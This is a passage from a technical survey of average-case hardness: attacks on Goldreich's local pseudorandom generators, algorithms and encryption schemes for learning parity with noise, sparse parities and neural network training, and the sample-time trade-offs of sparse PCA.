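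Low algebraic degree is another weakness. An attacker can replace every product of seed bits with a new unknown and solve the resulting linear system. For $P_5$ there are about $n^2/2$ products, so this attack needs about that many outputs. It might seem that a longer product, as in $y = x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4x_5\cdots x_q$, would force the attacker to use many more unknowns. But multiplying both sides by $x_4+1$ removes the long product, because $x_4(x_4+1)$ is always 0 modulo 2. What remains is

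$$(x_4+1)(x_1+x_2+x_3+y) = 0,$$

which has degree 2 however long the product was.

The predicate's *algebraic immunity* is the lowest degree that such tricks can reach. Applebaum and Lovett's *Algebraic Attacks Against Random Local Functions and Their Countermeasures* (2016) showed that a predicate with immunity $e$ is insecure once $m$ grows faster than $n^e$. It also refuted Applebaum's earlier conjecture that predicates with long products could fool all linear tests for outputs longer than $n^2$. These predicates are vulnerable because setting a single factor of the product to 0 leaves a linear predicate.

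As an alternative, Applebaum and Lovett suggested *XOR-MAJ* predicates, which XOR several bits with the majority of several others. The XORed bits provide resilience, and the majority function has the highest algebraic immunity possible for its number of inputs. *On the Algebraic Immunity* (Dupin, Méaux and Rossi, 2021) studies the trade-off between the two properties.

### Why cheap output bits matter

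Each output bit of $P_5$ depends on five seed bits, however long the seed is, so a machine with enough processors can compute the whole output in a constant number of steps. Each bit also needs only one multiplication. This is useful in *secure computation*, where several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their data, because the number of multiplications strongly affects the amount of work required. Couteau and colleagues describe a protocol that uses local generators to let two parties evaluate any Boolean circuit with a constant multiple of the work of an insecure computation.

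A more ambitious application is *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which rewrites programs so that, given two equally long programs with identical behaviour, nobody can tell which one a rewritten version came from. Jain, Lin and Sahai's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020) builds it from four assumptions. One is that a local generator exists with $m = n^{1+\tau}$ for some $\tau > 0$, and the other three concern algebraic groups and noisy linear equations.

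Obfuscation needs far fewer than $n^{1.5}$ outputs, but it needs very strong security. Ünal (2023), in *Worst-Case Subexponential Attacks on PRGs of Constant Degree or Constant Locality*, notes that a later construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai needs every fast test to have an advantage of at most $2^{-\lambda^c}$, where $\lambda$ is the security parameter and $c > 0$ is a constant. Random groups can't meet this standard, because two groups are identical with probability inverse polynomial in $n$, and their outputs then always agree. Cryptographers therefore require security only for most choices of groups, or process the output further. Tan and Vasudevan describe a method by Applebaum and Kachlon that makes the advantage smaller than any inverse power of $n$, but each output bit then depends on more seed bits.

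*Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) uses the generator in proof complexity. It assumes that, for some groups and predicate, no efficient proof system can show that typical random strings are not outputs of the generator. This assumption is stronger than ordinary pseudorandomness because the opponent may guess a proof instead of having to find it.

### Attacks on seeds of practical length

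Seed length determines whether these applications are practical. One obfuscation scheme, for example, needs resources proportional to the cube of the seed length. Couteau and colleagues therefore studied how short a seed can safely be.

The attack guesses some of the seed bits. Once $x_4$ is fixed, the product $x_4x_5$ becomes either 0 or $x_5$, so the equation is linear. Each seed bit appears in about $2m/n$ products, so guessing about $n^2/(2m)$ bits gives $n$ linear equations. The attacker tries every combination of guessed values, solves each linear system and checks the resulting seed against the output. If $m = n^s$, the running time is about $2^{n^{2-s}/2}$ times the time needed to solve one system.

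With 1,024 seed bits and 8,192 outputs, this estimate gives 64 guesses. Adding two outputs with the same product cancels the product, which gives about 64 extra linear equations in total. Guessing the most frequent bits first also reduces the number of guesses. In Couteau and colleagues' experiments, 39 guesses were enough on average.

Yang and colleagues choose which variable to guess next based on the values guessed so far. If a guess leaves an equation with only two variables, guessing one of them determines the other. This halves the exponent to about $n^{2-s}/4$. Their second attack makes fewer guesses and then applies a message-passing method used to decode error-correcting codes. The table shows the number of steps for some of the parameters that Couteau and colleagues published as challenges.

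| Seed bits | Output bits | Intended security | 2018 attack | 2021 attack by guessing | 2021 attack with decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1,080 | $2^{80}$ | $2^{91}$ | $2^{61}$ | $2^{52}$ |
| 4,096 | 82,500 | $2^{80}$ | $2^{91}$ | $2^{68}$ | $2^{58}$ |
| 512 | 690 | $2^{128}$ | $2^{140}$ | $2^{79}$ | $2^{68}$ |
| 4,096 | 47,600 | $2^{128}$ | $2^{140}$ | $2^{100}$ | $2^{78}$ |

For a 512-bit seed, the $n^{1.5}$ threshold is a poor guide to security. It is about 11,600 bits, but an output only a third longer than the seed already falls far short of 128-bit security. Yang and colleagues recommend more complex predicates for applications that need long outputs and high security.

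Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) have since attacked predicates based on majorities in *Attacks on Goldreich's Pseudorandom Generators by Grouping and Solving*. They collect outputs whose majority votes (or similar threshold rules) share several seed bits. If those bits are all 1, the votes are strongly biased towards 1, and the outputs become XOR equations with few errors. The attack took 71 hours on 14 processor cores to recover a 256-bit seed from an instance that a 2024 cryptographic protocol had used. The attack on Applebaum and Lovett's XOR-MAJ challenge is less effective, taking up to $2^{0.82n}$ steps, or about $2^{210}$ for a 256-bit seed.

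D'Antona, Méaux and Ünal (2026), in *On the Common Bias of Majorities*, broke most of the published parameters for generators of this kind, including those Fu and colleagues had proposed. Their test has an advantage of about $n^{-n/a}$ when each vote reads $a$ seed bits. With 1,000 seed bits, the advantage is one in a million for votes on 500 bits but only $10^{-150}$ for votes on 20. The attack therefore threatens generators whose votes read very many bits, but not those whose votes read few.

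### Low-degree evidence

*Public-Key Encryption, Local Pseudorandom Generators, and the Low-Degree Method* (Bogdanov, Kothari and Rosen, 2023) analyses $P_5$ with random groups and $m = n^{1.5-\delta}$. Its calculation depends on *hyperloops*, which are sets of $\ell$ outputs whose linear parts $x_1+x_2+x_3$ together contain each seed bit either twice or not at all. As in Feige, Kim and Ofek's groups of clauses, these parts cancel, so adding the outputs leaves a sum of $\ell$ products. If no two products share a seed bit, the sum is 0 with probability $1/2 + 2^{-\ell-1}$. A hyperloop therefore gives a linear test, which is weak when $\ell$ is large.

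Small hyperloops are rare, because the expected number with $\ell$ outputs is roughly $n^{-\delta\ell}$. Hyperloops become common only when $\ell$ reaches about $n^{2\delta}$. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the squared low-degree advantage at degree $D$ exceeds 1 by at most the expected number of hyperloops with $D$ outputs or fewer. The excess therefore tends to zero for degrees well below $n^{2\delta}$, even if the test depends arbitrarily on the public groups. By the usual rule relating degree to running time, detection should take time exponential in about $n^{2\delta}$. The best known distinguisher, which searches for hyperloops, takes about that long.

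This search is asymptotically faster than guessing seed bits, but slower for seeds of practical length. With 1,024 seed bits and 8,192 outputs, $n^{2\delta}$ is 16, so the search covers about $2^{164}$ sets of 16 outputs, while Couteau and colleagues' attack tries $2^{39}$ combinations of guesses. Because low-degree polynomials miss algebraic attacks, Bogdanov and colleagues treat low-degree evidence as a guide to design and a sanity check for constructions whose equations contain noise.

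### Groups with a hidden structure

Expansion, the only property Goldreich required of the groups, is not enough for security. *Expander-Based Cryptography Meets Natural Proofs* (Oliveira, Santhanam and Tell, 2018) gives attacks that work when the groups expand and a small circuit can compute them. Its unconditional result requires outputs longer than any fixed power of $n$.

Hair and Sahai achieved this for XOR-MAJ in *Expanding Codes with Polynomial Stretch* (2026), with outputs of polynomial length and groups of constant size. Any collection of up to $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ of their groups covers at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the positions it would cover if none overlapped. But the groups come from an error-correcting code, so the XOR parts of the outputs form a codeword and the majority votes act like errors. A polynomial-time algebraic test recognises codewords even when almost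 half their bits are wrong, and it distinguishes the generator's output from coin flips with constant advantage. This attack does not apply to random groups. OpenAI's Codex found the code, starting from a strategy that Hair and Sahai suggested and from earlier constructions, including one in *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) that gave easy noisy XOR systems with larger groups.

Such weaknesses can also serve as secret keys. In Bogdanov and colleagues' public-key encryption scheme, the key's owner plants many hyperloops of about $0.36\log n$ outputs each among otherwise random groups, then publishes all the groups. A sender encrypts a 0 by running the generator on a fresh seed and sending the output, and encrypts a 1 by sending random bits. The owner adds up the received bits in each hyperloop and checks whether unusually many of the sums are 0. An eavesdropper can find the hyperloops by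 exhaustive search in time $n^{O(\log n)}$, which limits the scheme's security.

Hair and Sahai hide a much larger structure, one of their own weak patterns, among random groups. The owner knows where the pattern is and applies the algebraic test only to its outputs. The scheme is secure only if an eavesdropper can detect neither the seed behind the output nor the pattern among the groups, and both are planted problems. Hair and Sahai prove that polynomials of degree up to $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ fail to detect the pattern.

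## Hidden parities and noise

Each output of the five-bit generator gives a linear equation in three secret bits, and about a quarter of these equations are wrong. *Learning parity with noise* (LPN) hides a secret in longer equations, each involving about half of the secret's bits. The secret $s$ is a string of $n$ random bits. A sample consists of a public string $a$ of $n$ random bits and a label

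$$y = a_1s_1 + a_2s_2 + \dots + a_ns_n + e \pmod 2,$$

where the noise bit $e$ is 1 with probability $\eta$, the *noise rate*. Without noise, the label would be the parity of the secret bits that $a$ selects. Under the null distribution, the labels are coin flips.

A reliable detector can also recover the secret. To find $s_1$, replace the first bit of every $a$ with a fresh coin flip. If $s_1 = 0$, that bit never affected the labels, so the data still look planted. If $s_1 = 1$, the labels are now independent of the altered strings, so the data look null.

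### Solving the equations

Without noise, Gaussian elimination finds the secret by adding equations to cancel the unknowns one at a time. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) gives the running time as about $Nn^2$ steps for $N$ samples and an $n$-bit secret. A 100-bit secret takes slightly more than 100 samples and about a million steps.

With noise, the same procedure fails because it expresses each secret bit as a sum of about $n/2$ labels. A sum of $t$ labels is correct with probability

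$$\frac12 + \frac12(1-2\eta)^t .$$

For 100 secret bits and 10% noise, a sum of 50 labels is correct about 50.0007% of the time.

The solver can instead look for samples without errors. It picks 100 samples at random, solves them as if they were all clean, and tests the result on other samples. The true secret fits about 90% of the labels, and a wrong one fits about half. All 100 samples are clean with probability $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000, so a computer soon succeeds. With 500 secret bits, the solver needs 500 clean samples, and the chance falls to about 1 in $10^{23}$. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* (Chen, Shu and Zhou, 2024) gives the number of attempts as roughly $e^{\eta n}$ for $n$ secret bits and noise rate $\eta$, which is polynomial only if $\eta$ is at most about $(\log n)/n$.

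Few samples are needed to determine the secret. A wrong candidate fits each label with probability 1/2, and counting all $2^n$ candidates shows that the true secret stands out once

$$N > \frac{n}{1-H(\eta)},\qquad H(\eta) = -\eta\log_2\eta-(1-\eta)\log_2(1-\eta).$$

At 10% noise, about 190 samples determine a hidden parity on 100 bits, and about 940 determine one on 500 bits. But no known polynomial-time algorithm can find the parity at a constant noise rate, however many samples it requests.

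### Adding samples in blocks

Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, reduced the damage from noise by adding far fewer samples together. Their algorithm finds the first secret bit as follows:

1. Divide each string into $a$ blocks of $b$ bits, so that $n = ab$, and draw $a2^b$ samples.
2. Group the samples by their last block. In each group, pick one sample, add it to all the others and discard it. The sums have only zeros in the last block, and this step loses at most $2^b$ samples.
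3. Do the same for each earlier block until only the first block can contain a 1. Each remaining sample is now a sum of $2^{a-1}$ original ones.
4. Look for the string $1,0,\dots,0$, which appears among the remaining samples with probability about 63%. Its label is a noisy copy of $s_1$.
5. Repeat with new samples and take a majority vote.

Rotating the strings gives the other secret bits in the same way. Using more blocks makes each block shorter, so each run needs fewer samples, but every extra block doubles the number of samples in each sum. Blum and colleagues balance the two by using $a = \frac12\log_2 n$ blocks. Each sum then contains about $\sqrt n/2$ samples, and the algorithm takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ time and about as many samples.

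With 500 secret bits and 25% noise, the block method works best with five blocks of 100 bits. Each sum contains 16 samples, so the vote needs about $2^{32}$ runs, or $2^{134}$ samples in total for each secret bit. That is impractical, but waiting for 500 clean samples would be worse, at about $2^{208}$ attempts. At 10% noise, waiting for clean samples is better, taking about $2^{76}$ attempts, while the block method needs about $2^{107}$ samples per bit.

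Much shorter sums exist among that many samples, but nobody knows how to find them quickly. Blum and colleagues note that a fast way to find nearly the shortest sum for a given target would cut the time to $2^{O(\sqrt n)}$.

They also asked whether a running time of $2^{o(n)}$ is possible with only polynomially many samples. Lyubashevsky's *The Parity Problem in the Presence of Noise* (2005) showed that it is, with $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ samples and time $2^{O(n/\log\log n)}$. The method makes extra samples by adding together random sets of about $n/\log n$ of the given ones. There are more than $2^n$ such sets, and Lyubashevsky proved that the sums behave like fresh samples with more noise. Their labels are so close to coin flips that the block algorithm can use only about $\log\log n$ blocks, which is why the running time is longer. *On Public Key Encryption from Noisy Codewords* later derived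 the same bound from an attack on a class of encryption schemes.

According to *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), these were still the best general bounds in June 2026. At low noise, refinements of the search for clean samples have improved only constants in the exponent. *Toward Quantum Advantage in Learning Parities with Structured Noise* (August 2026) explores quantum algorithms for a variant in which the errors follow a known rule, such as at most one wrong label in each small group of samples, but it does not attack standard LPN.

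| Noise rate | Best known time | Cryptographic use |
|---|---|---|
| $(\log n)/n$ | polynomial | none |
| $(\log n)^2/n$ | $n^{O(\log n)}$ | some hash functions |
| $1/\sqrt n$ | $e^{O(\sqrt n)}$ | public-key encryption |
| constant | $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ | authentication with a shared key |

### Encryption with a few wrong labels

In 2003, Michael Alekhnovich built public-key encryption from LPN with noise slightly below $1/\sqrt n$. Zémor's *Notes on Alekhnovich's cryptosystems* (2016) describes the original schemes and some simpler variations. In one of these, the key's owner picks a secret $s$ and publishes $N$ noisy samples, with $N$ a constant multiple of $n$. To send one bit, a sender picks a small random set of samples and adds up their strings and their labels separately. The sender adds the message bit to the sum of the labels and sends both sums.

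The owner knows $s$, so they can compute the parity for the summed string and subtract it from the summed label. This leaves the message bit plus the number of wrong labels in the sender's set, modulo 2. If $t$ of the $N$ labels are wrong and the sender picks $t$ samples, the set contains $t^2/N$ wrong labels on average. Decryption therefore works only if $t$ is below about $\sqrt N$, so the noise rate must be below about $1/\sqrt N$.

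If an eavesdropper cannot distinguish the published labels from coin flips, replacing the labels with coin flips would not change how well the eavesdropper does. The strings and labels would then form a purely random table, and learning anything from the sum of a few unknown rows of such a table is another form of LPN. For the scheme to be secure, the eavesdropper must fail both to distinguish the labels from coin flips and to learn anything from the sum.

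The low noise rate makes the keys large. Suppose $N = 2n$ and there are 128 wrong labels. An attacker who picks half the samples avoids every wrong label about once in $2^{128}$ attempts. To keep the average number of wrong labels in the sender's set at 0.1, the owner needs about 164,000 samples. Their strings take up 1.7 gigabytes unless a short seed generates them. Decryption still fails about 9% of the time, which the sender can fix by repeating the message.

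At still lower noise, reusing the random strings for a long time is risky because an attacker can study them in advance. *Decoding Balanced Linear Codes With Preprocessing* (Bogdanov, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has unlimited time to study the strings before seeing any labels and can save notes of polynomial length. The notes list small sets of samples whose strings add up to zero. The secret cancels from the sum of the labels in such a set, so an odd sum reveals an odd number of errors. Correcting a wrong label makes fewer of the sums odd, so the attacker can find the errors one at a time. This takes polynomial time at noise $(\log n)^2/n$, where attacks without preparation take $n^{O(\log n)}$. The attack does not work at noise $1/\sqrt n$, and Bogdanov and colleagues proved that a broad class of similar attacks cannot handle more noise than $(\log n)^2/n$.

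### When only a few bits matter

In the *sparse parity* problem, the strings are still random but only $k$ of the $n$ secret bits are 1, so the labels depend on only $k$ positions. This lowers the required number of samples to about $k\log n$ at a constant noise rate. Trying every set of $k$ positions takes about $n^k$ steps for fixed $k$. With 1,000 positions and $k = 10$, about 150 samples determine the set at 10% noise, but there are about $3\times10^{23}$ sets to try.

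*Finding Correlations in Subquadratic Time, with Applications to Learning Parities and Juntas* (Valiant, 2012) lowered the exponent from $k$ to less than $0.8k$ at any constant noise rate. A $k$-bit parity is the sum of two parities on $k/2$ bits each. The algorithm builds a table with one row per sample and one column for each set of $k/2$ positions, containing that set's parity. After the label is added to the column for one half of the hidden parity, that column usually equals the column for the other half, so the two are correlated in a table of otherwise nearly unrelated columns.

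Comparing every pair of columns would again take about $n^k$ steps. One of Valiant's methods codes the entries as $\pm1$, randomly divides the columns into groups, and adds up the columns in each group. This makes the table much narrower, and the correlation between two groups can still be detected if there are enough rows. Fast matrix multiplication compares all the groups at once, and a direct search inside the most strongly correlated pair of groups finds the two columns. A related method gives the final exponent of $\omega k/3$, which the October 2026 bound on the matrix multiplication exponent $\omega$ lowers to $0.75k$.

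At low noise, Chen and colleagues have a simpler algorithm. It picks a random set of $k/\eta$ positions, guesses that the set contains all $k$ relevant ones, ignores the other positions, and applies Gaussian elimination to about $k/\eta$ samples. The guess is right with probability about $(k/(\eta n))^k$, and the samples are all clean with probability about $e^{-k}$. With 10,000 positions, $k=5$ and 1% noise, this takes about 500 million eliminations on 500 equations each. Exhaustive search would consider $8\times10^{17}$ sets.

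All these running times have an exponent proportional to $k$. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) relies on the conjecture that no algorithm achieves $n^{o(k)}$. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) lists finding a polynomial-time algorithm for any $k$ that grows with $n$ as a long-standing open problem. Learning problems beyond parities also reduce to this one, including learning an arbitrary function of $k$ unknown bits.

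If the public strings are sparse instead of the secret, the samples are noisy XOR equations like those from Goldreich's generator. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) gives an algorithm for equations in five variables with noise $n^{-0.7}$. It uses about $n^{1.8}$ samples and takes time exponential in roughly $n^{0.1}$.

### Why averages are not enough

Learning parities is the standard example of a problem that statistical queries cannot solve. With bits coded as $\pm1$, different parities are perpendicular unit vectors, like the products $\chi_S$ in the low-degree calculation.

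For any query $\phi(a,y)$ with values between 0 and 1, the secret affects the average only through the correlation between its parity and half the difference $\phi(a,1)-\phi(a,0)$. By Pythagoras, the squares of these correlations over all $2^n$ secrets sum to at most 1/4, so at most $1/(4\tau^2)$ secrets can shift the average by more than $\tau$. With 100 secret bits and $\tau = 0.001$, a query can rule out at most 250,000 of the about $10^{30}$ possible secrets. For sparse parities, the same argument gives a lower bound of order $n^k$ queries when $k$ and $\tau$ are fixed.

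Gaussian elimination avoids this limit because it uses exact relations among individual samples. That makes noiseless parities an exception to hardness predictions based on statistical queries. The block algorithm also compares individual samples, and it tolerates noise. If the secret can be nonzero only in its first $\Theta(\log n\log\log n)$ positions, the block algorithm runs in polynomial time, while statistical query algorithms need more than polynomial time. This was the first known problem that a noise-tolerant algorithm could solve efficiently but statistical query algorithms could not. Blum and colleagues also proved that queries about groups of up to $O(\log n)$ samples add essentially no power.

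*Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning Parity with Noise* (2021) proves another unconditional bound, this one concerning memory. When samples arrive one at a time and each label is correct with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$, any algorithm needs either memory of order $n^2/\varepsilon$ or exponentially many samples, however much computing time it has.

### Neural networks on sparse parities

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts their weights using averages over batches of samples. This resembles making statistical queries, so a network should need about $n^k$ units of computation to learn a sparse parity. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested this on noiseless parities with $n$ = 10, 20 or 30 and $k$ = 2, 3 or 4. They used 15 network configurations and batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh samples. For every combination,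 at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials.

In most runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly. Random search would produce a similar pattern, but it would also succeed very early in some runs, and none of a million repeated runs did. The time to success also depended mostly on the network's initial weights and hardly at all on which samples it was trained on.

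Barak and colleagues explain the plateau with a calculation for a single neuron whose weights all start equal. The gradient for bit $i$ measures how well a majority vote over all the bits correlates with the label multiplied by bit $i$. This product is a parity on $k-1$ bits if bit $i$ is relevant, because the bit cancels, and a parity on $k+1$ bits otherwise. The majority correlates less with the larger parity. For even $k$, the difference is about $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so it becomes visible after averaging over roughly $n^{k-1}$ samples, or 27,000 for $n = 30$ and $k = 4$. Training gradually amplifies the relevant weights, starting long before the predictions improve. For an idealised network, they proved that the error is at least 49% for nearly all the training time before success.

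When the networks reused a small set of samples, they sometimes memorised it first and learned the parity much later, a delay known as *grokking*. The problems were tiny. Gaussian elimination solves a noiseless 30-bit parity from about 35 samples, and an exhaustive search has only 27,405 sets of four positions to check. The experiments therefore provide evidence about gradient descent but little about the hardness of LPN.

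Later work has used sparse parities to test training methods. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) trained two-layer networks with $(n,k)$ equal to (400, 2), (100, 3) and (50, 4) to study an optimiser meant to shorten grokking. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) used chains of three-bit parities to study training in which the model sees part of the solution. Revealing one relevant bit leaves a two-bit parity, which reduces the samples needed from about $n^2$ to about $n$. *Sometimes less is more* (October 2026) used noisy sparse parities to compare transformers with simpler networks.

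Statistical query bounds do not fully explain why parities are hard for neural networks to learn. The bounds show that every efficient statistical query algorithm fails on some parity, but an algorithm designed for one fixed parity could have the answer built in. In practice, networks also have difficulty learning the parity of all the bits, where there is no hidden set to find. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) proves hardness for individual parities when the learner is a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

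### Support from worst-case problems

LPN is closely related to *learning with errors*, which uses arithmetic modulo a larger number. The average-case hardness of learning with errors follows from the worst-case hardness of certain lattice problems. LPN has much weaker support of this kind.

Brakerski, Lyubashevsky and colleagues gave the first such result in *Worst-Case Hardness for LPN and Cryptographic Hashing via Code Smoothing*. They start from arbitrary strings, subject to mild conditions, whose labels have a few errors in arbitrary places. Adding up random sets of about $n/\log n$ samples makes the strings look uniformly random, so an LPN solver can work on the sums. But adding the labels also raises the noise rate. With sums of 100 labels, a noise rate of 1% becomes 43%, and 5% becomes 49.999%. The original noise rate therefore has to be at most about $(\log n)^2/n$, where an $n^{O(\log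 n)}$ algorithm already exists. Even then, the resulting LPN problem has noise extremely close to 1/2.

In June 2026, Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues found a way to use shorter sums. The summed strings are then no longer statistically random, but they only need to look random to fast algorithms. If they do, the LPN solver still works on them and recovers the secret. If they don't, some fast test distinguishes them from random strings, and that test solves a different problem, detecting noisy codewords of the *dual code*, which is defined by which sets of the original strings add up to zero. A fast LPN algorithm would therefore solve at least one of the two problems for every choice of strings.

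This supports the hardness of LPN at the noise rate that Alekhnovich's encryption needs. With 10,000 secret bits, for example, the reduction can add together about 40 labels, each with a noise rate of 0.025%, which gives LPN with noise of about 1%, or $1/\sqrt n$. The best known algorithms for both starting problems take more than polynomial time. But the assumption that some choice of strings makes both problems hard at once was new, and nobody had studied it independently. The reduction also requires the original errors to be random, whereas Brakerski and colleagues allow arbitrary ones.

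Aggarwal, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN*, show instead that LPN cannot easily be hard on only some random instances. They place $r$ small instances side by side and add their labels to produce one larger instance with more noise. Combining this with a method of Hirahara and Shimizu, they turn an algorithm that solves a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the large instances into one that solves all but a fraction $\delta$ of the small ones, where $r$ is of order $\frac1\delta\log\frac1\varepsilon$. The secret length and the noise rate are both smaller in the small instances, by a factor of about $r$. The result applies at noise rates that cryptographers use, but it is not a worst-case guarantee because it leaves out a small fraction of instances.

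## Sparse principal component analysis

*Sparse principal component analysis* (sparse PCA), like sparse parity, involves finding a small set of $k$ hidden positions among $n$. The data are real-valued measurements instead of bits, and the hidden positions stand out only because they vary together. For example, a biologist might measure the activity of 10,000 genes in each of $N$ tissue samples and look for 20 genes whose activity rises and falls together. Wang, Berthet and Samworth (2016), in *Statistical and computational trade-offs in estimation of sparse principal components*, list gene expression, image compression and the analysis of heart recordings among the method's many uses.

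In the standard model, which Johnstone and Lu introduced, each sample is a list of $n$ numbers

$$y = \sqrt{\beta}\,g\,x + z .$$

Here $z$ is a vector of $n$ independent standard normal entries, and $g$ is another independent standard normal number. Both are redrawn for each sample. The hidden direction $x$ is the same for all samples and has $k$ nonzero entries, each equal to $\pm1/\sqrt k$. The samples have variance $1+\beta$ along $x$ and variance 1 in every perpendicular direction. Under the null distribution, $\beta = 0$.

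The effect on any single coordinate is small. A hidden coordinate has variance $1+\beta/k$, and two hidden coordinates have covariance $\pm\beta/k$. With $k = 20$ and $\beta = 1$, the variance rises from 1 to 1.05, and the correlation between two hidden genes is about 0.05.

### What ordinary PCA needs

Ordinary PCA ignores the sparsity. It computes the sample covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, the average of $yy^\top$ over the samples, and outputs its top eigenvector, the direction along which the data vary most. With few samples and many dimensions, noise alone creates directions of high variance. The largest eigenvalue of null data is about $(1+\sqrt{n/N})^2$. For $n = 10{,}000$ genes and $N = 5{,}000$ samples this is 5.8, so PCA fails to detect a planted direction with variance 2.

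Ding, Kunisky and colleagues (2019), in *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA*, review the exact transition, which Baik, Ben Arous and Péché discovered. If $N \le n/\beta^2$, the top eigenvector becomes perpendicular to $x$ as $n$ grows. Above that number of samples, the squared cosine of the angle between them tends to

$$\frac{1-n/(\beta^2N)}{1+n/(\beta N)} .$$

For 10,000 genes and $\beta = 1$, this is zero up to 10,000 samples, 0.33 at 20,000 and 0.82 at 100,000. If $x$ is a completely random direction, no method works below the same threshold, even with unlimited computation. A method must therefore use the sparsity of $x$ to succeed with fewer samples.

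### Two ways to look for the hidden coordinates

Suppose the solver scores $M$ candidate directions by the variance of the samples along each. On null data each score is about 1, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/N}$, so the highest of them exceeds 1 by roughly $2\sqrt{(\ln M)/N}$. The true direction exceeds 1 by $\beta$. It wins if

$$N > \frac{4\ln M}{\beta^2} .$$

Exhaustive search tries every set of $k$ coordinates with every pattern of signs. The number of candidates $M$ satisfies $\ln M \lesssim k\ln n$, so the search needs on the order of $k\log n/\beta^2$ samples. Berthet and Rigollet (2013) show in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* that, up to constant factors, no test succeeds with fewer samples when $k$ is at most $n^{0.49}$.

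*Diagonal thresholding* is much faster. It computes the variance of each coordinate separately and keeps the $k$ coordinates with the largest variances. There are only $n$ candidates, but the variance of each hidden coordinate exceeds 1 by only $\beta/k$ instead of $\beta$, so the method needs on the order of $k^2\log n/\beta^2$ samples.

For 10,000 genes, $k = 20$ and $\beta = 1$, these formulas give 184 samples for exhaustive search, about 3,700 for diagonal thresholding and 10,000 for ordinary PCA. The first two methods look better than they are because their formulas leave out constants. With 3,700 samples, a hidden gene stands out by about two standard deviations, but so do about 160 other genes by chance. Including the factor of 4 raises the requirement for diagonal thresholding to about 14,700 samples, more than ordinary PCA needs. Diagonal thresholding has an advantage only for sparser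 directions, such as those with $k = 5$, where it needs about 900 samples even with the factor included.

A more careful count for exhaustive search gives about 1,000 samples. The search would have to examine $4\times10^{61}$ sets of 20 genes.

### Using the correlations

Diagonal thresholding uses only the $n$ diagonal entries of $\hat\Sigma$. The hidden coordinates also affect $k(k-1)$ entries off the diagonal, where the signal is $\beta/k$ and the noise is about $1/\sqrt N$. *Covariance thresholding* sets the small entries to zero and computes the top eigenvector of the resulting matrix. Like the step from degrees to eigenvectors for planted cliques, this saves a logarithmic factor. Deshpande and Montanari proved that, when $N$ is proportional to $n$, covariance thresholding finds the hidden set for $k$ up to a constant times $\sqrt n$, whereas diagonal thresholding is only guaranteed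 to do so for $k$ up to about $\sqrt{n/\log n}$.

Berthet and Rigollet's test instead uses a semidefinite program. It maximises the trace of $\hat\Sigma Z$ over all matrices $Z$ with trace 1, no negative eigenvalues, and entries whose absolute values sum to at most $k$. The matrix $xx^\top$ meets these constraints, so on planted data the maximum is at least the variance along $x$, about $1+\beta$. On null data the maximum exceeds 1 by at most $k$ times the largest error in any entry of $\hat\Sigma$, and that error is about $2\sqrt{(\ln n)/N}$. The test therefore works once $\beta$ is larger than $2k\sqrt{(\ln n)/N}$, so it again needs about $k^2\log n/\beta^2$ samples.

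The published theorem has much larger constants and would require almost five million samples for the gene example at a 5% error rate. But the argument uses only the size of the errors in $\hat\Sigma$, so it also covers non-Gaussian data.

### Trading time for samples

Ding and colleagues found a family of algorithms that connects diagonal thresholding to exhaustive search. Their method guesses $\ell$ of the hidden coordinates together with their signs. A correct guess gives a direction with excess variance $\beta\ell/k$, and there are about $n^\ell$ guesses, so the earlier inequality becomes

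$$N > \frac{4k^2\ln n}{\ell\,\beta^2} .$$

Guessing $\ell$ coordinates at once thus divides the required number of samples by $\ell$. To find the remaining coordinates, the algorithm takes a second batch of samples and keeps every coordinate that correlates strongly enough with the guess. The table shows the trade-off for the gene example, without the factor of 4.

| Coordinates guessed at once | Samples | Guesses to try |
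|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,684 | $10^4$ |
| 2 | 1,842 | $10^8$ |
| 3 | 1,228 | $7\times10^{11}$ |
| 5 | 737 | $10^{19}$ |
| 10 | 368 | $10^{36}$ |
| 20 | 184 | $2\times10^{67}$ |

The smallest workable $\ell$ for given data is about $k^2\log n/(\beta^2N)$, so the running time is exponential in $k^2/(\beta^2N)$, up to logarithmic factors. Ding and colleagues also calculated the low-degree advantage, which stays bounded up to degree $k^2/(\beta^2N)$ when $\beta^2N$ is below $n/3$. By the usual rule relating degree to running time, no algorithm should be substantially faster than theirs.

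The problem therefore gets harder gradually as the number of samples falls. When the hidden direction is not sparse, the running time is thought to jump from polynomial to nearly exponential at the threshold for ordinary PCA.

### The phase diagram

A diagram with $k$ on the horizontal axis and $\beta$ on the vertical axis summarises these results. *Computational Equivalence of Spiked Covariance and Spiked Wigner Models via Gram-Schmidt Perturbation* (Bresler and Harbuzova, 2025) gives its boundaries for $N \ge n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The problem is impossible below $\beta = \sqrt{k/N}$, is easy above $\beta = \min(k,\sqrt n)/\sqrt N$, and appears to be hard between the two curves.

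The upper boundary rises in proportion to $k$ until $k = \sqrt n$, because thresholding is the best fast method there. It is flat after that, because ordinary PCA does better and does not benefit from sparsity. The lower boundary keeps rising and meets the upper one only at $k = n$.

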